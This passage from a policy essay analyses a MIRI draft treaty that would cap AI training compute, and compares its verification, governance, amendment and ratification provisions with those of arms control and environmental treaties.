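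These checks would have to be very accurate. Ten thousand H100s at full speed for 90 days perform:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run at the draft's absolute limit of 10^24 FLOP would use only 1.3 per cent of the data centre's total computation. Inspectors who could account for 95 per cent of the centre's work would still not know whether the operator had broken the treaty, because the remaining 5 per cent would be enough for a run above the limit. Inspectors at plutonium plants have the same problem, and there too accounting works only in combination with direct surveillance.

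Governments would be especially reluctant to open military and intelligence data centres to foreign inspectors. Article VII allows the technical body to use more automated checks there and to give inspectors less physical access. This may be the only way to bring such sites under the treaty. But rivals are likely to suspect these sites most, and Scher and colleagues accept that different treatment could look unfair.

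### Researchers and whistleblowers

Research is harder to verify than chips because there is no stock to count, so Article IX relies on contact with researchers. Each party names an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields, explain the rules and set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials can interview researchers in any member country, though the researcher's own government may send an observer. The observer can stop an interviewer from bullying the researcher, but could also frighten the researcher into silence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which makes interviews practical for that group.

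Article X protects people who secretly report violations. It covers employees, officials, contractors and suppliers, as well as relatives who might suffer because of the report. Parties must prevent dismissal, prosecution, travel bans and other retaliation. Confidentiality contracts are void if they would stop someone from reporting. Parties must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and arrange safe travel.

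The NPT and the IAEA's agreements contain no similar protection, as Scher and colleagues point out. The clause could be valuable because a large secret project needs many people, some of whom may fear the system they are building. But it would be hardest to carry out in a country running an illegal project, where it is most needed. The government there would probably treat the informant as a spy, and asylum is useless to someone who can't leave the country. The draft makes retaliation a breach in itself, so other parties could at least object before they had proved anything about the project.

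### An inspection that the inspected state can block

The MIRI draft has a faster clarification procedure than the Chemical Weapons Convention, requiring a party to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The draft's challenge inspections are also faster, but much easier to stop.

| | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
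| Who can ask for access | IAEA staff | Any party | Any party, or the council itself |
| Votes needed to go ahead | None | None | Every council member |
| Votes needed to stop it | No voting procedure | 31 of 41 council members | One council member |
| Time allowed before access | 24 hours, or two during a site visit | Up to 120 hours after minimum notice | 24 hours after the council's decision |
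| Yearly limit | None | None | 20 in each country |

If American satellites showed a large undeclared data centre in China and the United States requested an inspection, China could veto the request on the council. The United States could likewise veto an inspection of a suspected American site, but the two countries could still agree to inspect any other state. Even if the council approved an inspection, the accused state would have to accept each inspector, so it could delay the visit by rejecting candidates.

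Neither country has to rely on the council under Article X of the MIRI draft. Each uses its intelligence services to run its own verification effort, and the technical body must give both countries everything it learns, unfiltered. The article also borrows from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to use "national technical means" such as satellites, not to interfere with each other's means, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The 1972 treaty added that neither side had to change its current construction practices. The MIRI draft leaves this out, so a party that built a data centre underground for ordinary security reasons could be accused of concealment.

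Independent verification would work fairly well at declared sites, where inspectors are permanently present and both countries see their reports, but less well at hidden ones. Satellite images can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not what the chips inside are calculating. An informant might know, but the treaty can't guarantee one. Challenge inspections exist for this situation, but the veto removes them for the two countries that Scher and colleagues consider most capable of building superintelligence.

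A defender of the veto could say that neither government would sign without it. No American president wants to justify letting Chinese officials into an intelligence agency's computer rooms. The other side can also draw conclusions from a veto. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a state refuses to cooperate, other states can presume a violation, as they do in nuclear matters.

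How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a site is illegal. A guilty government would block an inspection 95 per cent of the time, and an innocent one with military secrets 50 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance that the site is illegal after a refusal is:

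(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 17 per cent

That is hardly enough to justify sanctions, let alone an attack. If innocent governments refused only 5 per cent of the time, the figure would rise to about 68 per cent. Protecting secrets well would therefore make refusals more suspicious, because honest states would have less reason to refuse. The MIRI draft requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with sensitive information, but has none of the detailed managed-access rules in Part X of the chemical annex.

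Earlier treaties between rival powers offer a better model. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave the United States and the Soviet Union 20 short-notice inspections each a year for the first three years. New START, signed in 2010, allowed 18 a year. Both treaties limited these inspections to listed sites, which falls short of a right to inspect anywhere, but Washington and Moscow did accept inspections they could not veto.

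The MIRI draft could similarly turn its limit of 20 inspections a year into an entitlement and reserve some of them for undeclared sites. Excluding the accused state from the vote, as the chemical treaty does, wouldn't work on a two-member council, because the accuser would decide alone. The yearly limit would restrain that power, and a larger council would restrain it better. A more modest change would keep the veto but attach a consequence, such as presuming a breach after a state refuses twice to open the same site.

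### Feasibility, readiness and secrecy

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, drew on 18 expert interviews and existing literature for a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed a similar range of methods for MIRI. Scher later helped write the MIRI draft, so their study isn't an independent check on that draft. Both studies conclude that governments could verify an AI agreement, but that much of the technology isn't ready.

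Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, checking that declared computing is what its operator claims and checking that no large undeclared computing exists elsewhere. They describe six "layers" that could do both. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside equipment, one to examine the data passing between chips and the other to take physical measurements such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, so the failure of one would not ruin the system.

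The methods that depend on people are nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development, but they think physical access can often make up for this. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras before secure hardware is ready.

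Inspectors need to know enough about a computation to judge it, but giving them more access puts the model, data and code that its owner wants to protect at greater risk. One proposed solution is a small data centre that both governments trust, where inspectors could repeat part of the declared work without taking anything away. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Another proposal is equipment that reports only whether a rule has been broken, but both sides would have to trust whoever built it.

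Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power and slow useful innovation. They are particularly cautious about tools that can both monitor and disable chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Article VII of the MIRI draft would allow devices that let the council shut down chips remotely. A consensus rule is sensible for shutdowns because it stops one country from switching off another's computers, but the case for a veto over monitoring is much weaker.

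Baker and colleagues' optimism also concerns a less demanding treaty than the MIRI draft. They considered projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The MIRI draft calls for monitoring every group of more than sixteen H100s, and 2,000 H100s at full speed would reach its limit of 10^24 FLOP in about six days. Even if inspectors could eventually detect the largest projects, they might not be able to enforce the draft's much lower limits.

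Both studies recommend starting research and pilot projects before governments need them. The MIRI draft would have its technical body develop better tools, but that body would not exist until the treaty did. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure enough to monitor remotely would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be physically present, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors couldn't check.

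## Governing bodies and rules for changing the treaty

A treaty needs governing bodies to hire inspectors, read their reports and decide what to do when a report finds a problem. Most large treaties divide this work among three bodies. A conference of all members sets policy and approves the budget, a smaller executive council handles urgent business between conferences, and a secretariat of international officials runs the inspections and keeps the records. These bodies also update the treaty's technical rules. In an AI treaty that may be their most important job, because a limit on training gets weaker each year it stays the same.

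### Who gets a vote

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each party has one vote in the conference, so Malta's vote counts as much as China's. Members should try to reach consensus. If they can't, the chairman puts off the vote for 24 hours to allow more bargaining, and then two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Equal voting favours small states because there are so many of them.

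The council has 41 members, chosen by region for two-year terms. It gives more weight to states that have an industry to regulate. As a rule, 16 of the seats go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. An important decision normally takes two-thirds of the whole council, or 28 votes. Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean together hold 26 seats, two short of what they need to make such a decision alone, while the Western and Eastern European groups hold 15, one more than they need to block it.

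No country has a veto or a permanent seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. Members have generally worked by consensus, according to the OPCW (*Executive Council*), but they can outvote a government that holds out. A member can also lose its seat, as Russia did when it failed to win re-election in November 2023. The 2024–25 membership list includes the United States and China but not Russia.

The IAEA's board combines rank and election in a similar way. The outgoing board picks 13 of the 35 members from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the agency's general conference elects the rest. The major nuclear powers can therefore count on a seat, but they can still be outvoted. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3 to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, with Russia and China opposed.

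The MIRI draft has a council of the United States and China and a technical body that acts as the secretariat, but no conference of the parties. The council may invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive material, but they cannot vote.

| | Chemical weapons council | IAEA board | MIRI council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 41 | 35 | 2 at first |
| How states get seats | Election by region, with places for large chemical industries | 13 chosen for nuclear technology, 22 elected | Named in the text; later members by negotiation |
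| Usual voting rule | Two-thirds of all members | Majority of those voting | Consensus |
| Single-state veto | No | No | Yes |
| Who appoints the head of the secretariat | Conference, on the council's recommendation | Board, with the general conference's approval | Council, which can also recall the person |

Two governments can act as quickly as Scher and colleagues hope, provided they agree. If they don't, nobody can outvote them, and a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan could delay the budget or the appointment of a Director-General.

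The technical body would also have less independence than the secretariat of the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention forbids secretariat staff to take instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them. The MIRI draft has no such clause, although its staff would judge training runs in which both council members would have an enormous stake. Such a clause offers only limited protection by itself. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove the OPCW's first head, José Bustani, and the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

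*Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) builds on China's July 2025 call for a world AI organization. It proposes giving states equal standing in the plenary so that poorer countries have some leverage. Specialized bodies, such as one for testing advanced models, would each have a separate protocol and voting rules suited to their work. Brazil or India would probably find this more acceptable than a council of two. But the proposal leaves military AI to other treaties, so a government could avoid the organization's rules by calling a dangerous project military.

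### How a fixed cap loosens

A simple formula gives the rate at which better training methods weaken a fixed cap. Suppose methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, so that a given ability takes only 1/*g* of the computation it took a year earlier. If the cap is *T*, then after *t* years a developer who stays exactly at the cap can train a model that would once have taken:

*T* × *g*^*t*

For the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP and a delay of two years, this gives:

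*g* = 3: 10^24 × 3^2 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

*g* = 6: 10^24 × 6^2 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If *g* is 3, a training run could match that model after one year without breaking the cap. To keep the cap as strict as it was at the start, the parties would have to lower it after two years to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP if *g* is 3, or about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP if *g* is 6.

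The threshold for approval loosens at the same rate. It is a hundredth of the cap, so when *g*^*t* reaches 100, a run that needs no approval could do what the full cap originally allowed. That takes 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and 2.6 years if *g* is 6.

Nobody knows *g* precisely. Scher and colleagues take their value of 3 from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 14 months, so *g* could be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. Over two years, the cap would become about 3 times looser at the low value and about 28 times looser at the high value.

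Later evidence is mixed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the figure was about 4. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, so it missed many gains from post-training, and a *g* of 6 is not absurd. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured gains appear only in very large training runs and that small models have improved much more slowly. If they are right, a cap that keeps runs small would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it.

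The draft's restrictions on research are meant to push *g* towards 1, where a fixed cap would hold. Scher and colleagues don't expect them to succeed completely, so Article XIII lets the technical body test models from declared training runs and use the results to decide whether the limits need to change. This is a sensible way to measure the drift, but it covers only declared models, so the body would get no evidence from a group that found a better method in secret.

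### Amendments, annexes and adjustments

Treaties differ enormously in how easily their parties can change a numerical limit. The NPT is among the hardest to amend. Under Article VIII, a majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's board when the amendment is circulated. The same combination of states must then ratify the amendment, and it binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have never amended the NPT. This has been tolerable partly because the treaty contains no technical limit that goes out of date.

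Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single vote against an amendment to the main text defeats it, but a technical change to the annexes passes under Article XV if the council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference decides. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after notice of its approval, with no new ratification and no right to opt out.

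States used this route to add nerve agents after the Salisbury poisoning. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a proposal in October 2018, Russia made its own, and the conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020. The delay did little harm, since the convention's purpose test already banned these agents as weapons. An AI treaty would offer less protection during such a delay, because its general ban on superintelligence is much harder to apply than its cap.

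The ozone treaty comes closest to solving the problem of a limit that has to change. Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties "adjust" the cuts for chemicals already controlled. Governments must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting. They should seek consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of those voting can decide, if they include majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the depositary sends it to the parties. When the United Nations announced the adjustments of September 1997, it simply told governments when they would enter into force.

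The parties have made adjustments at seven meetings, from 1990 to 2018. The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The adjusted text required them to end that use from 1996, except for essential uses. Governments have always reached consensus on adjustments, but the possibility of a vote probably made consensus easier to reach.

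Bringing a new chemical under control requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted one for hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants, in Kigali in October 2016. It entered into force in January 2019, and the United States didn't ratify it until 2022. The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a quick procedure for lowering the compute cap and a slow one for adding a new kind of limit, such as a cap on the computation used to run models.

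The voting rule for adjustments used to favour large states more. At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. The London amendment of 1990, in the text published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced this requirement with the separate majorities. If an AI treaty used the original rule but counted AI chips instead of chemical consumption, any country with more than half of the chips would have a veto. If it instead required separate majorities of states with and without large data centres, the leading countries could block a change together but not alone, though the United States and China would probably prefer the veto.

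The table uses the formula for erosion to show how much looser a cap would become during a slow procedure for changing it.

| Procedure | Time taken | If *g* = 3 | If *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change under the MIRI draft | None | No loosening | No loosening |
| Montreal adjustment | At least 12 months | 3 times | 6 times |
| Annex change (nerve agents, 2018–2020) | About 20 months | About 6 times | About 19 times |
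| Amendment with ratification (Kigali, 2016–2019) | About 26 months | About 11 times | About 50 times |

### Thirty days

The MIRI draft avoids these delays by giving the Director-General an emergency power. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the compute limits, the cluster size that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Over thirty days, even a *g* of 6 would loosen a cap by only about 16 per cent, so the emergency power is mainly useful for sudden discoveries.

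Suppose the technical body learns of a method that cuts the necessary computation tenfold, and the Director-General lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day. A month later, the council has to approve the lower cap, and either the United States or China can refuse. The government best placed to use the method would be the most tempted to refuse. A refusal would return the cap to 10^24 FLOP, which with the new method would be enough to do what used to take 10^25.

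The draft could reverse the default, so that a lower cap stayed in force until both countries agreed to raise it. The Chemical Weapons Convention does something similar for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop them. But one appointed official, with the support of one government, could then shut down legal projects indefinitely. A longer period, perhaps six months, would at least make a refusal less convenient without making the official's decision permanent.

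The wording also needs work. Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but it isn't clear whether a member could use it on the first day of an emergency change. The draft doesn't prevent the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. Article III has the technical body "propose" ordinary technical changes, whereas Article XIV says that it "may change" definitions subject to a veto, so it is unclear whether silence from the United States and China counts as approval.

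Changes to the articles themselves need only the council's consensus. The council must send a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation and consider their suggestions, but it doesn't have to accept any. Scher and colleagues write that such revisions "require substantial support from the parties", but under Article XIV the support of two is enough. The other parties could raise complaints at a review conference every three years, but the conference could not overrule the council.

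Scher and colleagues also argue that the consensus rule protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. It does, but it makes tightening them just as hard, so when a treaty's limits weaken by themselves, a deadlock helps whoever wants them weaker.

### Approving one text and living under another

Any quick procedure raises a legal objection. A parliament might approve a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and two years later its citizens could be subject to a cap of 10^22 that it never debated. International law allows this because the state agreed to the procedure when it joined, but national constitutions may be stricter.

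The best-known American case concerns methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests. The 1997 adjustments required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on at later meetings. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which no more than 7,659 could be new supply. They also said that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorized the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting those stocks, which appear to have been at least as large as the whole American allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued.

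The group lost in August 2006. Randolph (2006), in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that American courts could not enforce the parties' later decisions as law. He reasoned that otherwise Congress would either have given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate. He imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and thought nobody would say that American law had changed if officials later met and agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour.

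Duncan Hollis, who had been a lawyer for the American delegation at the ozone meetings in 2003 and 2004, criticized the ruling in a 2006 Opinio Juris post, *NRDC v. EPA*. He pointed out that a decision can bind the United States under international law even if no American court will enforce it. The court did not consider this possibility and called the decisions political commitments. Hollis feared that other judges would treat aviation standards and the ban on commercial whaling the same way.

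The ruling concerned only decisions on exemptions, not adjustments. Congress had written into the Clean Air Act that the protocol includes adjustments the parties adopt, but for methyl bromide it told the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the one in effect on 21 October 1998. In a comment on Hollis's article, John Knox noted that the court's reasoning could still create problems for adjustments, which the protocol expressly makes binding.

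For an AI treaty, domestic law matters as much as the treaty clause. If Congress copied the figure of 10^24 into a statute and the treaty cap were later lowered, the new cap would bind the United States at once, but an American company could lawfully ignore it until Congress changed the statute. If the statute instead referred to the cap "as changed under the treaty", the new figure could apply to the company immediately, though its lawyers would certainly cite the methyl bromide case. The American veto would help the government's argument a little, since no lasting change could pass without an American official's consent. Other countries could not make that argument, because their parliaments could be bound by amendments that none of their representatives had approved.

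Drafters have several replies, one of which is to let a state opt out within a fixed period. Under the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, a country that departs from an international standard must notify the aviation agency, and Völkerrechtsblog credits the resulting publicity with encouraging compliance. Opting out has worked less well under international whaling rules. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, so it isn't bound by it, and its ships still hunt whales. If a treaty capped compute, the state that opted out would probably be the one the others were worried about.

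A sunset clause is safer, since the new limit applies to everyone while governments consider it. It also fits well with reporting to parliament. A national law could require the government to send an emergency change to a committee within, say, three days, and to hear the committee's view before voting on whether to extend it. Thirty days is short for this but could be enough. The committee might have to meet in secret, because explaining why the cap had to fall could show others how to exploit the new method.

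Parliaments could also approve the cap's changes in advance. The treaty might lower the cap by a factor of three each year unless the council agreed to stop, much as the ozone treaty lists dated cuts. Legislators would then know what they were accepting, and a deadlock would no longer weaken the limit. However, *g* is uncertain, so the schedule could be too strict or too loose. After two years, the cap would be almost three times stricter than intended if methods actually improved by a factor of 1.8 a year, and four times too loose if they improved by a factor of 6.

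## Signature, ratification and approval at home

Most governments sign a treaty first and seek their legislature's approval afterwards. A treaty can therefore have many signatures and few parties for years.

### Between signature and ratification

A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has only the duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000, then ended this duty in May 2002 by announcing that it would not join.

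Lawyers usually read the interim duty as barring only acts that would make later performance impossible or pointless, such as destroying a painting that the state had agreed to return. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019), in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*, call Article 18 one of the convention's most opaque provisions because it defines neither the limits of the duty nor the consequences of a breach.

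A government that had signed the MIRI draft could probably let a company train a model above the 10^24 FLOP cap before ratification, since dozens of models that large already exist. A deliberate attempt at superintelligence would be a much clearer breach of its obligations as a signatory. The draft also creates an incentive to train models before the treaty enters into force, because any model that exists on that day counts as an old one, which its owner can keep running. A freeze that began at signature would remove this incentive, but governments would have to accept the hardest obligation before their legislatures had approved it.

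Only ratification commits a state to carrying out the treaty. The delay between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and change its laws. Approval does not oblige the government to ratify. An American president, for example, can decline to ratify a treaty that the Senate has approved.

### Reservations

Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention set the default rules on reservations, which states use to exclude or change part of a treaty when they join. A reservation must be in writing, and other states normally count as having accepted it if they do not object within twelve months.

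Other states can apply a reservation against the state that made it. Suppose France joined an AI treaty with a reservation that closed its military data centres to inspectors. If Japan accepted the reservation, it could refuse French requests to inspect its own military data centres. If Japan objected but still wanted the treaty to apply between the two countries, the inspection clause would not apply between them to the extent of the reservation, so France would get much the same result. Japan could avoid this only by refusing to let the treaty apply between them at all.

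Reservations are tolerable when a treaty is a set of two-way bargains, but disarmament depends on everyone giving up the same thing. The reservations to the 1925 ban on poison gas, for example, reduced it to a promise not to use gas first. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore forbids reservations to any of its articles (Article XXII), and the 2017 nuclear ban treaty also forbids reservations.

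The MIRI draft has no clause on reservations. Under the default rules, a reservation about asylum for whistleblowers might be valid, while one about the training cap surely would not be, since it would defeat the draft's purpose. However, each party would have to judge this for itself. Article 20 of those rules has an exception that could help. If a treaty sets up an international organization, a reservation requires acceptance by the organization's competent body. So if the draft's coalition counts as an organization, the United States and China could reject other countries' reservations. A sentence forbidding reservations would be simpler, though it would irritate the US Senate.

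### Three American routes

The Congressional Research Service explains that American law uses "treaty" only for agreements that receive the Senate's consent, a narrower meaning than in international law. Most countries have one procedure for joining a binding agreement, but *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement* describes three for the United States.

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present approve. If all 100 attend, 34 can block it, and in theory those 34 could represent states with about 7 per cent of the population.

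A congressional-executive agreement needs the approval of both houses, as an ordinary law does. A simple majority is enough in the House of Representatives, but opponents in the Senate can usually prolong debate unless 60 senators vote to end it. The choice is therefore often between a treaty, which needs 67 senators, and an agreement that needs 60 senators and a majority of the House. Presidents use congressional-executive agreements mainly for trade, but Richard Nixon used one in 1972 for an interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers.

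The president can make a sole executive agreement without asking Congress. The United States used such agreements with the Soviet Union to set up their hotline in 1963 and to arrange for each country to notify the other of missile launches in 1988.

Duck of Minerva's *The Paris Agreement* (2016) notes that the United States joins the vast majority of its international agreements through executive agreements, usually with Congress's approval, rather than through Senate treaties. Oona Hathaway, a law professor, counted 375 Senate treaties and 2,744 congressional-executive agreements between 1980 and 2000. Congress often approves the latter in advance, in a general statute, so her figures exaggerate how easily a president could use one for something new.

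A president could probably agree alone to the early stages of MIRI's path, such as secure channels and advance notice of training runs, which resemble the hotline and launch agreements. The full agreement would almost certainly need Congress. In 1997 the Senate declared that it would consider agreements that significantly limit American armaments only as treaties. Senators could cite that declaration because the draft would restrict military AI as well as civilian AI. But the declaration doesn't bind a later Congress, and a 1961 arms control statute allows either a treaty or legislation.

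A Senate treaty is harder to get approved than a congressional-executive agreement, but it may be a more durable commitment. Law professor Julian Nyarko compared American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and found that the treaties lasted longer. Part of the difference may come from presidents choosing the Senate for the agreements they most want to last.

### "Shall" and "should" in Paris

The final draft of the Paris climate agreement, in December 2015, said in Article 4.4 that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by setting targets for absolute, economy-wide cuts in emissions. The American government could not accept the word "shall" without congressional approval. Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, cites reports that tired staff had put the word in by mistake.

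"Shall" would have created a new legal duty. American officials apparently thought this would require approval by two-thirds of the Senate or majorities in both houses, and they had no hope of getting either. The secretary of state, John Kerry, refused to support the text unless the word changed. According to Lederman, the French hosts reportedly warned that reopening the text could wreck the deal, because India and others wanted changes too. The word became "should", which made the sentence a recommendation.

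The Paris Agreement was still a treaty under international law, and some of its other provisions were binding. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) distinguishes the legal form of an agreement from the force of each provision, which depends on that provision's wording. An American diplomat argued that the binding parts were consistent with agreements the United States had already approved. President Obama accepted the Paris Agreement on 29 August 2016 without a vote in Congress.

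Critics saw this as a way around the Constitution. A statement published by the House Science Committee argued that the agreement had all the hallmarks of a treaty and should have gone to the Senate. It quoted a French minister's remark that if the deal went to Congress, "they will refuse". Werksman, a lawyer who has worked on the climate negotiations on and off since 1991, describes how the agreement accommodated American domestic politics. The United States joined quickly this way, but a later president had little in American law to undo, and Donald Trump announced a withdrawal in June 2017.

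It isn't clear that the change of verb affected what governments did about emissions. Lederman quotes Bodansky's view that two decades of research had not settled whether legally binding wording improves compliance.

Turning the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP cap on training runs into a recommendation would defeat its purpose. A weak emissions target still reduces warming a little, but a single training run above the cap could cause the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent, and a recommendation would leave every government free to permit one. The president also couldn't claim that Congress had already approved the cap, because no earlier treaty contains it.

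### The Chemical Weapons Convention in the Senate

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention on 13 January 1993, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Supporters called off a vote in September 1996 after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against the treaty. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, also opposed it. By April 1997 the convention was about to enter into force without the United States.

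Party leaders then agreed on a way to bring it to a vote. Supporters and opponents negotiated 28 conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, they also agreed to eliminate five "killer" conditions that would have prevented ratification. One of the five would have made the United States wait for Russia. The Congressional Record shows that on 24 April the Senate rejected the resolution in a prearranged voice vote, immediately reopened it and approved the 28 conditions as a block.

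The Senate approved the resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted in favour, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. The resolution would have failed if eight of its supporters had voted against it. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) called the resolution one of "unusual breadth and scope".

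Several of the conditions in the resolution by the U.S. Senate (1997) would matter for an AI treaty:

| Condition | What it required |
|---|---|
| 1 | The president must tell all other parties that the Senate keeps its right to attach reservations, despite the treaty's ban |
| 6 | Any amendment must go to the Senate as a new treaty |
| 10 | Compliance means performance, "not … efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply" |
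| 18 | No sample collected in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory |
| 22 | American contributions are limited to $25 million a year, with some exceptions |
| 28 | If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials must first get a criminal search warrant |

President Clinton ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the day after the Senate consented. In his *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), he certified that the United States had notified the other parties that the Senate claimed the right to attach reservations despite the treaty's ban on them. The Senate attached no formal reservation, but its Condition 18 has much the same effect as one, because it bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, while the convention lets them use approved laboratories there. So a ban on reservations can't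 stop a legislature from writing exceptions into domestic law.

After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress still had to pass a law before inspectors could enter private chemical plants. It passed the law in October 1998, nearly eighteen months after the convention took effect for the United States, and industrial inspections didn't start until 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no party that right. Other governments can cite this exception to justify their own.

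The 1998 law reached the Supreme Court in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, had learned that her husband was the father of her friend's baby. She repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car, letterbox and door handle, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. The law had copied the convention's broad, purpose-based definition, which seemed to cover what she did.

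All nine justices ruled for Bond. Six held that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to make an ordinary local assault a federal crime. They did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack, as the court had held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). The other three justices would have ruled that the law went beyond Congress's powers. An AI law would be safer on this point, because Congress can regulate interstate trade in chips and computing without relying on a treaty. But the case shows that a court may read a treaty definition more narrowly once it becomes criminal law.

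### China, Britain and the European Union

China deposited its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States, with far less public argument. Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, and the president carries out the decision. The treaties that need this step under a 1990 law include those that conflict with existing Chinese laws. The committee meets about every two months and in practice does not defy the Communist Party's leaders. Approval of an AI treaty could take weeks once the leaders wanted it, but they could leave the treaty with the committee indefinitely if they lost interest.

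In the United Kingdom, ministers ratify treaties, but a 2010 law normally requires them to place the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days first. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, the government can explain why it wants to proceed, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can delay a treaty indefinitely by repeating its objection. The House of Lords can only force ministers to give an explanation. A treaty doesn't change British law by itself, so Parliament would also have to pass an act to make the training cap binding on companies.

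The European Union can join a treaty in its own right. The Council, which represents the member governments, approves most important agreements after the European Parliament consents. If a treaty also covers matters that the member states control, each of them usually has to ratify it too. In 2016 the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, delayed the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. The trade provisions have applied provisionally since 2017, but several member states have still not ratified the whole agreement.

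Both the EU and its member states would probably have to join an AI treaty. The EU already regulates civilian AI, but its treaties leave national security to each member state, and the MIRI draft covers military data centres.

| Route | Who approves | What can block it |
|---|---|---|
| US treaty | Senate | 34 senators, if all 100 vote |
| US congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress | A House majority or, usually, 41 senators |
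| US sole executive agreement | President | No vote beforehand |
| China | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Party leaders |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, after showing the treaty to Parliament | Repeated votes in the House of Commons |
| EU with its member states | EU institutions and every member state | Any one member state |

### Why treaties stall

The US Senate rarely defeats a treaty outright. It rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, and in December 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people received 61 votes to 38, five short of the two-thirds needed. More often, a treaty never comes to a vote. A labour convention on the right to form unions has been pending in the Senate since 1949.

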